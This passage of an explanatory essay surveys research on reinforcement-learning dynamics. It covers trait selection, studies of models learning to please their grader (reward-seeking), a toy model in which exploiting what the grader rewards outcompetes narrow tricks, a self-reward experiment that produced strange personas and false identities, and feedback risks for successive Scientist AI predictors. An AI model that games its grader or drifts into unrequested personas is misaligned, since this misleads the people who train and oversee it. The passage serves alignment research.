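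*Beam Model Technical Report (2026)* estimates before training how a behaviour will change, using how common it is and how much better than average the replies containing it score. In a related formula, reward rises in proportion to how much rewards still vary within each group. With one constant fitted on a single run, the formula's predictions of the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs correlated with the real gains at 0.79. Behaviours already present when reinforcement learning began often changed greatly in frequency during it, so checking a model only at the start would not be enough.

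Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the different training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It is meant to help developers find which pressure favours an unwanted trait, so that they can change that part of the training instead of suppressing the trait.

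*Physics of RL*, a post with a mathematical toy model, proposes that more diverse training makes a model more likely to reason about how to get reward, rather than learn separate habits that happen to earn it. Suppose that 1,000 updates are divided evenly among ten kinds of task, and each successful use of a strategy multiplies its odds by 1.01. If a trick works on only one kind of task, its odds grow by a factor of 2.7 over 100 updates. Working out what the grader rewards helps on all ten kinds, so the odds of that strategy grow by a factor of about 21,000. It could therefore overtake the tricks even if it was very rare at first.

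Reinforcement learning has increased reward-seeking in some tests on real models, but not all. Apollo Research and OpenAI used synthetic documents to teach models what their grader liked and what some other authority liked, then checked whom the models tried to please. They found that reward-seeking increased during reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

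Selection can also favour good traits. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI study in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness also improved scores on other alignment tests. They found the same effect in GPT-OSS-20B, which also became better at resisting prompts meant to give it a harmful persona. Results on other models were much weaker, possibly because the newer ones had less room to improve.

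### When the model sets its own reward

The result of training also depends on the model's starting point and on chance. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates what it calls "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Training can only reinforce what the model samples, so a behaviour that is common at the start collects more reward and is then sampled even more. If two behaviours get the same reward, a few lucky draws early on could determine which one becomes more common.

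In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) tested an extreme version of this by letting a model choose its own rewards. Qwen3.5-2B answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself. After each answer, it chose a number from 0 to 9 without any criteria, and training used that number as the reward. Zhong ran the training 60 times, starting from the same model and using the same prompts in the same order.

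All 60 runs ended somewhat differently. One model wrote blissful prose, another wrote like a party loyalist, and another produced hyphenated nonsense. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, some versions gave other identities, including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China. Many also claimed to have feelings, although some of these answered yes to almost any question.

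This is close to takeover in the strict sense. Nobody asked for these characters, the scores came from the model itself, and each character stayed in the weights when a new conversation started. Since everything else was the same within each version of the experiment, the character that emerged must have depended largely on chance. The runs resemble ideal sampling in that each settles on one character, but the characters vary widely across runs. However, Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project, and a two-billion-parameter model with no outside standard for its answers is unusually easy to take over. A developer's reward would normally keep the model closer to the Assistant, or pull every run towards the same flaw.

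### Successive Scientist AI datasets

The Scientist AI design excludes this kind of training, because its Predictor gets no reward for what its answers cause. But new data will keep appearing after the Predictor's release, and a later version would need to learn from it. Bengio and colleagues bar the consequences of an answer from the current run's dataset, but allow people to record them as ordinary observations in a larger dataset for a later run.

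The delay removes an incentive to steer. While a new Predictor is training, its own answers have not yet affected anything, so no candidate can score better by having made the world more predictable. The old Predictor may have made the world more predictable, but that makes the data easier for every candidate equally. The new Predictor could still inherit a tendency to steer if developers started its training from the old weights. Training from scratch avoids this and should also make subliminal learning less likely, since that usually needs a shared starting model.

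The old answers could also enter the new dataset. An answer would be recorded as "an earlier Predictor gave statement X a probability of 70%", just as a newspaper's claim is recorded with who made it. The larger dataset already contains all the evidence behind the old answer, so treating the 70% as further evidence would count that evidence twice. The label prevents this, as it does for a scaffold's record of its own estimate, provided the new Predictor accounts for where the 70% came from.

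The label gets lost when people repeat the answer as their own opinion. Suppose five people read the Predictor's forecast and state on their websites that X is true, without mentioning the forecast. The dataset correctly records that five websites made the claim. If the new Predictor treats them as independent sources, each of which multiplies the odds of X by 1.5, the probability rises from 70% to about 95%. People may then repeat the new answer more confidently, and the next Predictor would be trained on what they write.

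An ideal Bayesian would consider that the websites might share a source, and the recorded dates would help, because all five claims appeared after the forecast. But the Predictor would have to make this inference for every topic people ask it about. The more people rely on it, the fewer independent opinions remain. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody select the data to mislead the Predictor, but people who sincerely repeat its answers don't break that rule.

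Labels also can't undo an answer's effects on the world, so a new Predictor will still learn about a world that its predecessor helped to make. If a forecast started a run on a bank and the bank failed, the next dataset should include the failure. Recording the forecast as an intervention lets the new Predictor learn that the forecast contributed to the failure, rather than that the bank had been weak all along.

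An answer can also prevent people from collecting data. Suppose the Predictor gives a bridge a 2% chance of having a hidden fault, so inspectors go elsewhere. A year later, nobody has reported a fault. If the next Predictor assumes that inspectors would have found and reported 90% of faults, it will lower its estimate to 0.2%, making an inspection even less likely. If the data recorded that inspectors skipped the bridge because of the forecast, the estimate would stay at 2%, but only an inspection could show whether 2% was right. Inspecting some bridges at random would provide that evidence.
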